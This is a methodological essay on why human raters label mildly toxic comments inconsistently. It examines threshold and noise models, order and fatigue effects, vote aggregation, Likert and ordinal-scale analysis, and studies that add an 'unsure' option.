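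These figures probably overstate how common switching is, as Verheyen and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose categories in which earlier research had found two groups. Ordinary noise must also have moved some students between groups, since the model had only 20 or 24 answers per category. But most of the students who switched clearly belonged to one group or the other in each session.

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity lets raters do the same thing, because it mentions both rudeness and the likelihood that someone will leave the discussion. The headline comment is plainly a little rude, but it would drive few people away. If Ana thinks mainly about rudeness on Monday and mainly about people leaving on Friday, her $s$ will drop even though the comment and her threshold haven't changed.

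A numerical scale can show changes in a rater's judgment that don't cross a yes-or-no threshold. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored texts from 0 to 100 for subjectivity, then scored some of them again. As a control, the researchers included texts whose two original scores were within three points of each other. These scores also moved, mostly by no more than 25 points. Scores moved most for the texts with the widest initial gaps, as we should expect, since a wide gap is often a sign that at least one of the original scores was a fluke.

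In the second round, the two raters agreed with each other more closely (a correlation of 0.68) than either agreed with their own earlier scores. Independent random noise alone in their perceptions wouldn't produce this pattern, so they must have moved towards some shared understanding of the scale or of subjectivity.

### When the threshold changes

Raters normally see a comment in the middle of a long list, and the items before it can influence their answer. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this effect in existing datasets by testing whether a worker's last answer helped predict the next one, after controlling for the correct answer.

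The previous item can affect how a rater judges the next one, but not always in the same direction. When workers judged which of two events came first, giving one answer made them less likely to give it again. Among the more accurate workers, an answer that had a 50% chance of following its opposite had only about a 36% chance of being repeated. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a "no" is due after a "yes". Another is contrast, where an item looks mild because the last one was extreme. When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, the effect was reversed, and a good translation raised the score of the next one. Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect on any single emotion when workers rated news headlines for emotions such as anger and disgust, the task most like toxicity labelling, but they had only 1,000 ratings for each emotion.

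They recommend giving every worker a different random order, so that these influences cancel out in the average, though they still affect each individual's ratings. If raters see the comments in the same order in both rounds, each comment follows the same neighbour twice, which helps the rater to be consistent. If the order changes, the headline comment might follow a death threat in the first round and a recipe in the second.

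Desensitisation works over longer stretches. After an hour of reading slurs, a rater may no longer register a snide comment as toxic. In the model, the rater's threshold has risen. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,000 tweets that 908 Americans had labelled in batches of 50. The order of tweets within each batch was random. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language".

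The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. About 15 people labelled each tweet, and all of them saw it at the same position in the batch, so a few unusually nasty tweets near the start could skew the whole trend. The published standard errors are about the size expected if all 44,550 labels were independent. Accounting for repeated labels of the same tweet could easily double them, which would leave the hate speech result on the edge of significance. Beck and colleagues note that the fixed order also kept them from testing why the labels changed, and suggest that tiredness or boredom may be the cause.

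If tiredness caused the change, it must have made raters lean towards "no" rather than answer at random. Near the start of a batch, they called roughly 30% of tweets hateful and close to 60% offensive. Random answers would have moved both figures towards 50%, raising the first and lowering the second, but both fell. Either the raters had become harder to offend or they had stopped reading closely enough to notice hateful and offensive content.

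An effect of this size would explain little of the inconsistency anyway. Suppose a rater calls a tweet offensive 80% of the time when it comes first and 75.5% of the time when it comes fiftieth. Two labels from the first position would differ 32% of the time, and one label from each position would differ 35% of the time. For a borderline tweet, the change in position would add no inconsistency, because a rater with a 50% chance of either answer is already as inconsistent as possible. The effect could be larger for moderators and professional raters, who review far more than 50 comments.

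Fatigue can also make a rater erratic without pushing the answers in one direction. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), one rater's work deteriorated in streaks of consecutive tweets, especially near the end of each set. This was only one person, whose task of writing out the unstated premises of political arguments is much harder than labelling toxicity. Koriat and Sorka cite research on attitudes in which people's judgements vary with their mood, but none of the labelling studies here recorded the raters' moods.

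A rater's threshold can also jump from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether the use of antithesis in passages from research papers was annoying. One of them found 5.6% of recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch, so something had changed between them, perhaps because the first results were already in when the second batch began.

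### Telling the causes apart

Zhang and colleagues remark that slips, such as misclicks, are easy to include in a statistical model but hard to distinguish from other causes of disagreement. Telling them apart is impossible when each rater labels a comment only once, but much easier when raters label the same comment repeatedly, because different causes produce different patterns of labels.

| Cause | Comments that receive contradictory labels | Direction of the changes | If the first two labels differ, the third |
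|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around the threshold | Mostly borderline ones | Both ways equally | matches the second half the time |
| Slips | Clear ones as well | Both ways on a balanced set of comments | matches the second half the time |
| A lasting change of belief | Those between the old and the new threshold, or on one topic | Mostly one way | nearly always matches the second |
| A passing shift, such as a bad mood | Mostly borderline ones | Mostly one way within a session | goes back to the first if the shift has passed |

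Raters sometimes hit the wrong button. If a rater does this 3% of the time, two labels they give the same perfectly clear comment will differ about 6% of the time. These slips don't change the rate for a comment right on the threshold, because its two labels already differ half the time.

The attention checks in the bilingual study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) allow a rough estimate of how often raters would contradict themselves through slips alone. Since 22 of 28 raters got all eight checks right, the slip rate would be about 3% if everyone was equally prone to slips. A slip in either of two ratings would then produce contradictions on about 6% of clear comments. Slips at that rate would explain less than a quarter of the contradictions among the raters who passed. The French rater's record on comments that weren't doubtful indicates that this rater almost never slipped.

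Most repeat studies are weak on these clear comments, because researchers interested in contested material tend to include few or none. A better design mixes repeats with obvious cases throughout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes such a design for a different task, in which people rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Raters saw some pairs again in reverse order, and other pairs consisted of two identical responses, for which only one rating makes sense. Ratings of the repeated pairs changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

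Raters who reject their own earlier labels may have made a mistake, or may never have been sure. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, explained their labels, and later judged whether each explanation held up. In 37.6% of the pairs, at least one rater rejected a label or explanation of their own. With about four labels per pair, that might be a tenth of individual labels. *VariErr NLI* counts these as errors, but some may reflect uncertainty, especially as the researchers had picked sentence pairs that were known to divide people.

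*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a refinement, with invented examples. If two raters both change their own labels for "Oh, that's just perfect." when asked again, the remark itself is probably ambiguous. If only one does, the likely cause is something about that rater, such as a tendency to miss sarcasm. This test would give the wrong answer for the headline comment. Ben would label it "not toxic" every time, while Ana would keep changing her label because the comment is close to her threshold and far from Ben's, not because she is missing a cue.

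Speed and confidence may be more useful for telling wavering from misclicks. Koriat and Sorka found that when people answered the same question differently on different occasions, they gave their less usual answer more slowly and with less confidence. Wavering raters should show the same pattern, while a misclick should be as quick as any other click.

Zhang and colleagues say that beliefs evolve, and cite research showing that the intensity of hateful comments on online platforms has shifted over time. That research concerns what people write, so it doesn't show that raters have changed their minds. To find out whether they have, we need to look at the direction in which their ratings changed.

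*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* reports a small test in which two raters each saw 80 passages a second time without being told. One rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. If changes in both directions are equally likely, a split at least as uneven as three to four is certain, so the p-value is 1. The other rater changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Two changes will both go the same way half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. Neither result suggests a change of belief, but with so few changes, the test had little chance of finding one. Even if all of a rater's changes went the same way, there would have to be at least six for a p-value below 0.05.

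Researchers should run this test separately for each rater. If half the raters became stricter over a year and the other half became more lenient by the same amount, the changes would cancel out in the pooled data and look like noise. The same can happen within one rater who has become stricter about jokes about religion and more lenient about swearing.

A one-way shift in a rater's labels between two sessions could come from a lasting change of belief, or just from a bad mood or a run of nasty comments. Researchers need a third session to tell which. Suppose a rater's first two labels for a comment differ. If the rater is only wavering, those two labels were equally likely to come in either order, so the third matches the second exactly half the time. This is true however likely the rater is to call the comment toxic, so researchers can pool easy and borderline comments without knowing which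 is which. After a lasting change of belief, the third label should nearly always match the second.

Gordon and colleagues found Jigsaw comments that the same rater had labeled three or more times. If the order of the labels was kept, these comments could show how many of the contradictions were changes of mind.

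## What do binary and Likert labels fail to record about a slightly toxic comment?

Most datasets contain one label from each of a handful of raters, and few contain repeat labels from the same rater for the same comment. Information can be lost when a rater who finds a comment slightly toxic has to choose one option from a short list, and again when the dataset's builders combine the raters' choices.

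### Majority votes on mild comments

Suppose five raters answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic, and each has a response probability of 0.3.

| "Toxic" answers out of five | Chance | Fraction | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36.0% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.1% | 0.8 or 1 | 1 |

The majority label is 1 only 16% of the time. Otherwise it is 0, the same label a non-toxic comment would get, so the mild toxicity goes unrecorded.

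Recruiting more raters makes the majority label worse at separating slightly toxic comments from harmless ones. A majority vote tests whether the average probability of a "toxic" response is above one half. More raters make that test more reliable, so comments at 0.3 and comments at 0.02 get the same label more often. With 25 raters, the majority label for a comment at 0.3 would be 1 only about 2% of the time. The fraction of raters who answer "toxic" keeps more of the information, but with five raters it would still be 0 for that comment about one time in six.

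In *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) report that about 31% of individual answers in Civil Comments were "toxic" or "very toxic", but only 17% of comments counted as toxic when they turned the answers into yes-or-no labels. The two figures needn't match, since some comments had more raters than others, but many "toxic" answers evidently went to comments that were labeled 0.

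Even the fraction of raters who call a comment toxic doesn't show why they disagree. It would be about 30% if every rater had a 0.3 probability of calling the comment toxic, but also if 30% of raters always called it toxic and the rest never did. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two cases, because about 42% of raters would contradict themselves in the first and none would in the second.

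A few repeat labels would be enough to tell these two extremes apart. If five members of the wavering crowd labelled the comment twice, the chance that all five repeated their first answer would be only 7%. With ten members, it would be 0.4%. Real crowds are usually a mixture of the two and would need more repeats. The comparison would also be complicated by raters who slipped or remembered their first answer.

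### Mild rudeness and doubtful meaning

A vote share also mixes up how toxic a comment is with how sure people are of what it means. Everyone might agree that the remark about reading past the headline is slightly rude, while only a quarter of raters think that is enough to call it toxic. Three quarters of raters might take another imaginary comment, "I know which street you live on," as friendly talk between neighbours, while a quarter take it as a threat. Both comments would get a share of 0.25 on a yes-or-no question.

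A moderator should handle the two comments differently. For the street comment, the moderator should read the rest of the conversation. For the headline comment, the moderator mainly has to decide how much rudeness the site will tolerate.

A five-point severity scale, from 0 ("not toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"), distinguishes the two comments if someone looks at more than the average rating.

| | Headline comment | Street comment |
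|---|---|---|
| Share answering "toxic" to a yes-or-no question | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answers on the five-point scale | All "slightly toxic" | 75% "not toxic", 25% "extremely toxic" |
| Average score | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition Index | 0 | 0.5 |
| nDFU | 0 | 0.33 |

The average score of 1 stands for "slightly toxic", which describes the headline comment well and fits neither reading of the street comment. The last two rows are measures of how far raters fall into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, define the Opposition Index as

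$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

On a five-point scale, $P_{\text{low}}$ is the share of raters who chose one of the bottom two options, $P_{\text{mid}}$ the share who chose the middle one, and $P_{\text{high}}$ the share who chose one of the top two. Pavlopoulos and Likas's normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU) measures how far the ratings depart from a single peak. In ratings with a single peak, options become steadily less popular on either side of the most popular one. nDFU is the largest rise that breaks this pattern, divided by the share of the most popular option.

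Splits like the one over the street comment occur in real data. Zhang and Çöltekin cite a joke that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable that day. Three raters called it offensive, three called it inoffensive, and nobody chose "maybe".

Both measures are unreliable with few raters. If five people rated the street comment, there would be a 24% chance that none read it as a threat, and both measures would then be 0. With five raters, the Opposition Index can't exceed 0.8, because five people can't split evenly. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict the index from a comment's text, and for the most divisive comments the predictions stayed around 0.4. They suggest that such comments were rare in the training data, that a few stray answers can inflate the index, and that some of the opposition comes from the raters rather than the text.

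These measures describe a group of raters, so they can't show that one rater is torn between two readings. If Ana thinks the street comment might be a threat but probably isn't, she can answer "not toxic" or "extremely toxic", or compromise on "moderately toxic". The compromise would record a level of toxicity that she doesn't think the comment has under either reading, and it would lower the Opposition Index as though people disagreed less.

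### Which scales have a place for "slightly toxic"?

The complaint by Zhang and colleagues that raters cannot signal a slightly toxic comment also applies to label lists other than Jigsaw's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses only "Very Toxic", "Toxic" and "Not Toxic". It defines "Toxic" as rude and somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion, and "Not Toxic" as not rude and unlikely to make you leave. The headline comment is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so it meets half of each definition. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a list like Jigsaw's, with "Hard to say" between "Not toxic" and "Toxic".

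Like the five-point scale, the seven-point scale in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) has the missing option. Its second point is "Slightly toxic", defined as a "mildly negative or dismissive tone", which fits the headline comment almost perfectly.

A mild option on a rating scale can measure more than mildness. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses a five-point scale for chatbot replies, with "Mild Toxicity" in the middle and "Minimal Toxicity" one step below it. "Minimal Toxicity" covers replies that readers may interpret as "slightly impolite or unclear". A rater could reasonably choose it either because they are certain that a reply is slightly impolite or because they can't tell what it means.

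The seven-point scale has a similar problem at the other end. Most of its points describe how bad the language is, but the highest is defined to include text that many people would probably find offensive. That criterion depends on the share of raters who would be offended, so a remark that many people find only moderately offensive could meet it.

### One option, different thresholds

A rater who chooses "slightly toxic" has still told us only that their impression fell between two thresholds, and other raters may have put those thresholds elsewhere. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) expresses this as an equation, using a family of models named after the statistician Georg Rasch. It compares the probability that a rater chooses option $k$ with the probability of the option just below it:

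$$\log\left[\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}\right] = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hard it is for comments to score highly on the question, $\alpha$ is the rater's "severity", and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to option $k$. Confusingly, a higher severity means that the rater is less likely to call comments hateful, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains.

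The same equation could apply to toxicity. Suppose Ana is equally likely to call a comment "slightly toxic" or "not toxic", and Ben's $\alpha$ is higher than hers by 1. His odds of choosing "slightly toxic" over "not toxic" are then $e^{-1}$, or 0.37 to 1. When he chooses one of those two labels, he chooses "slightly toxic" only 27% of the time, even though the comment's $\theta$ is the same for both raters.

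Estimating $\alpha$ requires each rater to label many comments, and a single number per rater may not be enough. Ben might use "slightly toxic" readily and "extremely toxic" very rarely, but the equation moves all of his thresholds by the same amount.

The equation also lets us check whether raters use an option as an intermediate step. If the estimated threshold for moving up to an option is higher than the threshold for moving beyond it, that option is not the most likely answer at any degree of toxicity.

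Jigsaw's "Hard to Say" looks doubtful by this standard. According to Pavlopoulos and Likas, it accounts for 0.5% of the answers in Civil Comments. The most likely of four options has a probability of at least 25%, so if every comment has the same number of answers, "Hard to Say" can be the most likely answer for at most about 2% of comments. Raters must have sorted nearly all the slightly toxic comments into "Toxic" and "Not Toxic".

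### Moderate or unsure?

When researchers convert answers to numbers, they often place an option like "I'm not sure" in the middle, as Goyal and colleagues did. For a dataset of offensive posts, Zhang and Çöltekin coded "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2. A post that might be very offensive and one that is definitely a little offensive can then both receive a 1.

People also use middle options to mean different things, even when the wording suggests a neutral opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports a 2008 survey in Britain in which interviewers asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Each question had a middle option such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", and the interviewers asked everyone who chose it what they meant. Only 13% to 25%, depending on the question, said they had an opinion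 in the middle. Most of the rest had no opinion.

People who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely than others to hide their lack of opinion by choosing the middle option, which suggests embarrassment rather than laziness. In a follow-up with a new sample, interviewers showed half the people a card that included "don't know" and the other half a card that left it out. Both groups chose the middle option equally often.

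We shouldn't expect such extreme figures for toxicity. The researchers chose topics that few people had thought about, whereas a rater has the comment in front of them and no interviewer to impress. Having no opinion also differs from hesitating between two readings, so personality questionnaires may be a closer comparison. In *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales*, Kulas and Stachowski found that respondents tended to give middle answers slowly, chose them more often when an item was unclear, and often meant "it depends". A rater who can't see what a comment is replying to could easily mean the same.

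Toxicity labelling can also produce the opposite confusion. The wording of Jigsaw's middle option explicitly expresses doubt, but it is also the only option between "Toxic" and "Not Toxic". A rater who is sure that the headline comment is slightly rude might choose it for its position, despite its wording. Researchers could check with a follow-up question like the British survey's, asking raters whether they meant that the comment was somewhat toxic or that they couldn't tell.

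### Scales that turn back into yes and no

Researchers who collect graded answers often discard the grades. They choose a cutoff, count every answer at or above it as "toxic", and use either the fraction of toxic answers or the majority label. The cutoff determines whether an answer of "slightly toxic" counts as toxic.

Suppose five raters answer "slightly toxic", "slightly toxic", "moderately toxic", "moderately toxic" and "very toxic".

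| Lowest answer that counts as toxic | Fraction | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly toxic" | 1.0 | 1 |
| "Moderately toxic" | 0.6 | 1 |
| "Very toxic" | 0.2 | 0 |

A pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* used the middle cutoff. Zhang and Çöltekin used the strictest cutoff as a baseline for their models, on data from the same project. Neither cutoff counts "slightly toxic" as toxic, so a comment that every rater found slightly toxic would get a fraction of 0 under both.

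Another pilot in the same project may show the effect of a cutoff. The researchers had 200 people rate 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of Perspective's score range. Comments scored between 0.5 and 0.7 came out as "not toxic" overall, although the score is supposed to estimate how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The researchers may have counted only ratings of "moderately toxic" and above, as in the other pilot. That would have left out people who found a comment slightly toxic and would have answered "toxic" to a yes-or-no question. Perspective may also have scored these comments too high.

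Collapsing a scale also hides opposing views. Pavlopoulos and Likas give the example of a post that 49% of raters score 5 for "very toxic" and the rest score 1 for "clearly civil". Its majority label is 0, the same label given to a post that every rater found civil.

### Why averages of ordered answers can mislead

Averaging the scores avoids a cutoff, but it treats the options as evenly spaced. Howcroft and Rieser (2021) point out in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* that we can't infer the distances between options from their order. The step from "not toxic" to "slightly toxic" may be much smaller than the step from "moderately toxic" to "very toxic".

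Suppose the five options correspond to true degrees of toxicity of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, while the researcher scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If every rater calls one comment "moderately toxic", its average score is 2 and its average degree is 0.3. If half the raters call another comment "not toxic" and half call it "very toxic", its average score is 1.5 and its average degree is 0.35. The second comment has the higher average degree but the lower average score.

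Evenly spaced steps wouldn't remove the problem. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that the average score depends on the spread of people's impressions as well as their centre. Suppose raters move up one option each time their impression passes 1, 2, 3 and 4 on an underlying scale, and impressions follow a bell curve. All impressions below 1 become "not toxic" and score 0, including those of very friendly comments, which may lie below zero on the underlying scale.

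| Comment | Average impression | Standard deviation of impressions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

Comments A and B make the same impression on average, but B's average score is nearly five times as high, which is a false alarm. Comment C makes a more toxic impression than B on average but gets a lower average score, which is an inversion. A comment with an average impression of about 1.27 and the same standard deviation as C would get the same average score as B, so a real difference would go unnoticed. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* illustrates all three errors in a graph.

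This happens because scores can't go below 0. When people disagree about B, the high impressions raise its average score, but the low ones can't pull it down enough to balance them. Toxicity labels are especially prone to this because raters call so many comments "not toxic". A mild comment whose meaning people dispute will tend to get a higher average than an equally mild comment that everybody understands the same way. Recruiting more raters won't help, since the scores in the table are the ones that an unlimited number of raters would produce.

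Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model, which is the threshold model with several thresholds. If $\mu$ is the average impression, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\tau_{k-1}$ and $\tau_k$ are the thresholds on either side of an option, the probability of that option is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Fitting the model to many comments at once estimates the thresholds and each comment's $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the steps needn't be equal and disagreement needn't distort the average. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on such models. But the model assumes that impressions follow a single bell curve, which is wrong for the street comment, because its impressions cluster around two readings. Five answers per comment also give only a very rough estimate of $\sigma$.

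Researchers rarely use such models. Liddell and Kruschke checked the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", and every one that analysed ordered answers treated them as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models* puts the number of articles at 68. This survey doesn't show how often the practice led to a wrong conclusion.

To estimate one disadvantage of the practice, Howcroft and Rieser simulated studies that compare two text-generating systems. They based the settings on existing ratings of generated text and checked how often each statistical method detected a true difference. The ordinal model did better in every setting, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the conventional model with 100. However, they generated the ratings from an ordered-probit model, which gave the ordinal model an advantage it might not have with real raters.

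A simpler precaution is to compare the answers at every cutoff before comparing averages. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad. With "never" scored as 1 and "always" as 5, the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75. But 30 Marines and 20 students answer "always", so we can't tell from the averages which group is sadder in general.

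If one comment has at least as large a share of raters at or above every cutoff as another, and a larger share for at least one cutoff, its average rating will be higher however the options are spaced. The headline and street comments fail this test. All raters label the headline comment "slightly toxic" or above, compared with 25% for the street comment, but 25% label the street comment "extremely toxic" and none give the headline comment that label. The test also detects the inversion between B and C. It does not detect the false alarm between A and B, because B has the larger share at every cutoff even though the average impressions are equal.

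### Do raters' scores rise with severity?

Researchers can partly test whether people use the points of a scale as intended. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether higher scores go with more severe content. Nobody can observe severity directly, so they compared the scores with yes-or-no reference labels from either experts following written guidelines or crowd raters outside the group under examination.

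Their first measure, monotonic precision area (MPA), checks whether each higher score is a stronger sign of harm. For every score $s$, they calculate Precision($s$), the share of items with that score that the reference labels call harmful. They then compare it with the highest precision among the scores below:

$$Y(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(\text{Precision}(s)-\max_{0\le j\le i}\text{Precision}(j)\right)$$

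The MPA is the sum of $Y(s)$ over all scores divided by the largest possible sum, or 0 if the result is negative. Suppose that 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the items at scores 0 to 4 are harmful according to the reference. Then $Y$ is 0.1, 0.5, 1.4 and 2.2 for scores 1 to 4, which adds up to 4.2. The maximum for a five-point scale is 6, so the MPA is 0.7.

The other measure is weighted recall area (WRA):

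$$\text{WRA}=\sum_{s} P(S<s \mid \text{harmless})\cdot P(S=s \mid \text{harmful})$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Ties count as failures, so a rater who gives nearly everything the same score will do badly. A rater who picked among five scores at random would get 0.4.

In simulations, Mishra and colleagues found that the two measures detect different faults. When simulated raters lowered some of their scores, WRA fell and MPA hardly changed. The reverse happened when they gave harmless items a 0 and severe items a random score above 0. Older statistics such as Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, behaved much like WRA.

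Mishra and colleagues then applied the measures to crowd ratings of AI-generated images, scored from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. They divided the raters into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and used each group's most common score for an image. Against the experts' labels, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. These groups separated harmful from harmless images about as well as the others, but their finer distinctions matched the experts' labels less closely. For East Asian raters overall, the share of images that experts called unsafe didn't rise consistently between scores 1 and 3, where a slightly harmful image would belong.

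Groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when their labels were compared with those of the other crowd raters, but not when they were compared with the experts' labels. A low score can therefore mean that a group sees severity differently from whoever supplied the reference labels, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

They also analysed the comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, using the other raters' answers at all four possible cutoffs as the reference. Groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, as did LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results, perhaps because they knew the slang.

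Results for the images also varied with the type of harm. These are the ranges across the five ethnic groups, measured against the experts:

| Type of harm | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.34–0.45 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Violence | 0.25–0.31 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Bias | 0.18–0.21 | 0.48–0.54 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that crowd raters respond least to the severity of bias, which is harder to judge objectively. The evidence for a difference between bias and violence is fairly weak, because WRA is nearly the same for both and MPA depends on how many images the experts called unsafe. If the experts called few of the bias images unsafe, precision would be low at every score, which would limit how far MPA could rise.

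MPA is also an odd measure of fine distinctions. A group gets a perfect 1 if none of the images it scores 0 or 1 are harmful and all of those it scores 2, 3 or 4 are, a pattern that might come from raters making only a yes-or-no judgment. If the harmful share instead rises evenly from 0% to 100% across the five scores, the MPA is only 0.83.

Wavering could also lower both measures, and the data contain no repeated ratings to show how much raters wavered. Raters may not have agreed on what the numbers meant. For an image generated from the request "stubbed toe nothing gory", 14 of 35 ratings were a 2, a score the paper describes as "slightly unsafe", "unsafe" and "moderately harmful" in different places.

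The experts answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so if they all call two images safe, the test can't show whether a rater was right to score one of them 0 and the other 1.

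## Do an "unsure" option or more scale points make raters more consistent?

More options give raters more ways to describe a slightly toxic comment, but may or may not make them more likely to give the same answer when they rate it again. There are good arguments on both sides about whether an "unsure" option would.

An "unsure" option could make raters more consistent if they know which comments they find doubtful. If Ana can't decide about the headline comment, a yes-or-no question forces her to guess, and she may guess differently next time. With an "unsure" option, she can answer "unsure" both times and keep "toxic" and "not toxic" for comments she is sure about.

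The threshold model gives a reason to doubt that an "unsure" option makes raters more consistent. The option replaces Ana's single threshold with two, one on each side of "unsure". Her impression of a comment still varies as much between readings, so she can now waver at either threshold. Hampton and colleagues compare this to English law, where a criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, while in a civil case one side only needs the better argument. In their view, juries don't find the stricter standard any easier to apply.

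### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a comment sits at 0, the centre of Ana's scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. With one threshold at 0, she answers "toxic" half the time, so if she rates the comment twice, her two answers match half the time.

Now put one threshold at −0.5σ and another at +0.5σ. She answers "not toxic" 31% of the time, "unsure" 38% and "toxic" 31%. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is

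$$0.309^2 + 0.383^2 + 0.309^2 \approx 0.34$$

| Ana's two answers | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 34% |
| One of them "unsure", the other not | – | 47% |
| One "toxic", the other "not toxic" | 50% | 19% |

Ana perceives the comment just as she did before, but exact agreement has fallen by a third. Most of her contradictions are now milder, though, and complete reversals have dropped from 50% to 19%. Exact agreement doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts a move from "toxic" to "unsure" the same as a move from "toxic" to "not toxic".

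Her answers also reveal more about how toxic she finds the comment. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data let us estimate an unknown quantity. If we know where Ana's thresholds are, one yes-or-no answer about this comment carries 64% of the Fisher information in her raw impression, and one answer with "unsure" available carries 80%. Four answers with "unsure" available therefore give about as much information as five yes-or-no answers.

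The same thing happens across a whole set of comments. Suppose their toxicity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2σ, and we set the thresholds so that Ana uses every option equally often. She labels all the comments twice, and we score the options 0, 1 and so on.

| Format | Same answer twice | Correlation between the two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80% | 0.59 |
| Three options | 65% | 0.69 |
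| A perfectly fine scale | Almost never | 0.80 |

Each extra threshold gives Ana another chance to contradict herself, which lowers exact agreement. It also separates comments that used to share a label, which raises the correlation. The same change of format can therefore make her look more or less consistent depending on the statistic, so a fair test has to account for the number of options.

### Four experiments with an "unsure" option

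Hampton and colleagues made this allowance by scoring each threshold separately. They merged "unsure" with "false" and counted how often a student's answer stayed on the same side. They then merged "unsure" with "true", counted again, and averaged the two results. This made the three-option results comparable with those of students who had only two options.

In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements, then judged them again a week later in a different order. Some statements were about categories ("An olive is a fruit"), some about general knowledge ("North Korea is larger than South Korea") and some about the student's own life ("I have met a celebrity"). Half the students answered "true" or "false". The other half could also answer "Not 100% sure either way", and were told to choose "true" or "false" only if completely certain.

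The second experiment was larger and tested categories alone. Sixty-two students judged 132 items twice, two weeks apart, with "maybe" as the extra option for about half of them. In the third, 44 students judged statements about general knowledge, their beliefs ("The death penalty is wrong") and their aspirations ("I want to do a parachute jump").

| Experiment | Statements | Consistency with two options | Consistency with three, scored comparably | "Unsure" answers repeated |
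|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Categories | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| 1 | Own life | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| 1 | General knowledge | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | Categories | 83.2% | 83.6% | 54% |
| 3 | Beliefs | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 3 | Aspirations | 91% | 89% | 58% |
| 3 | General knowledge | 81% | 92% | 91% |

The consistency figures for the third experiment follow from rounded percentages, so they could be off by a point or so.

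Adding a "maybe" option made students more consistent only on general knowledge. For categories, the threshold model's prediction was almost exactly right. Students who had the option were no more consistent when answers were scored comparably, and their exact agreement was lower, at 74% against 83% for students without it in the second experiment.

Hampton and colleagues calculate that the second experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points. That looks too high, because their standard errors imply a confidence interval for the difference of roughly −2 to +3 points. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but not one as large as the 8 points for general knowledge.

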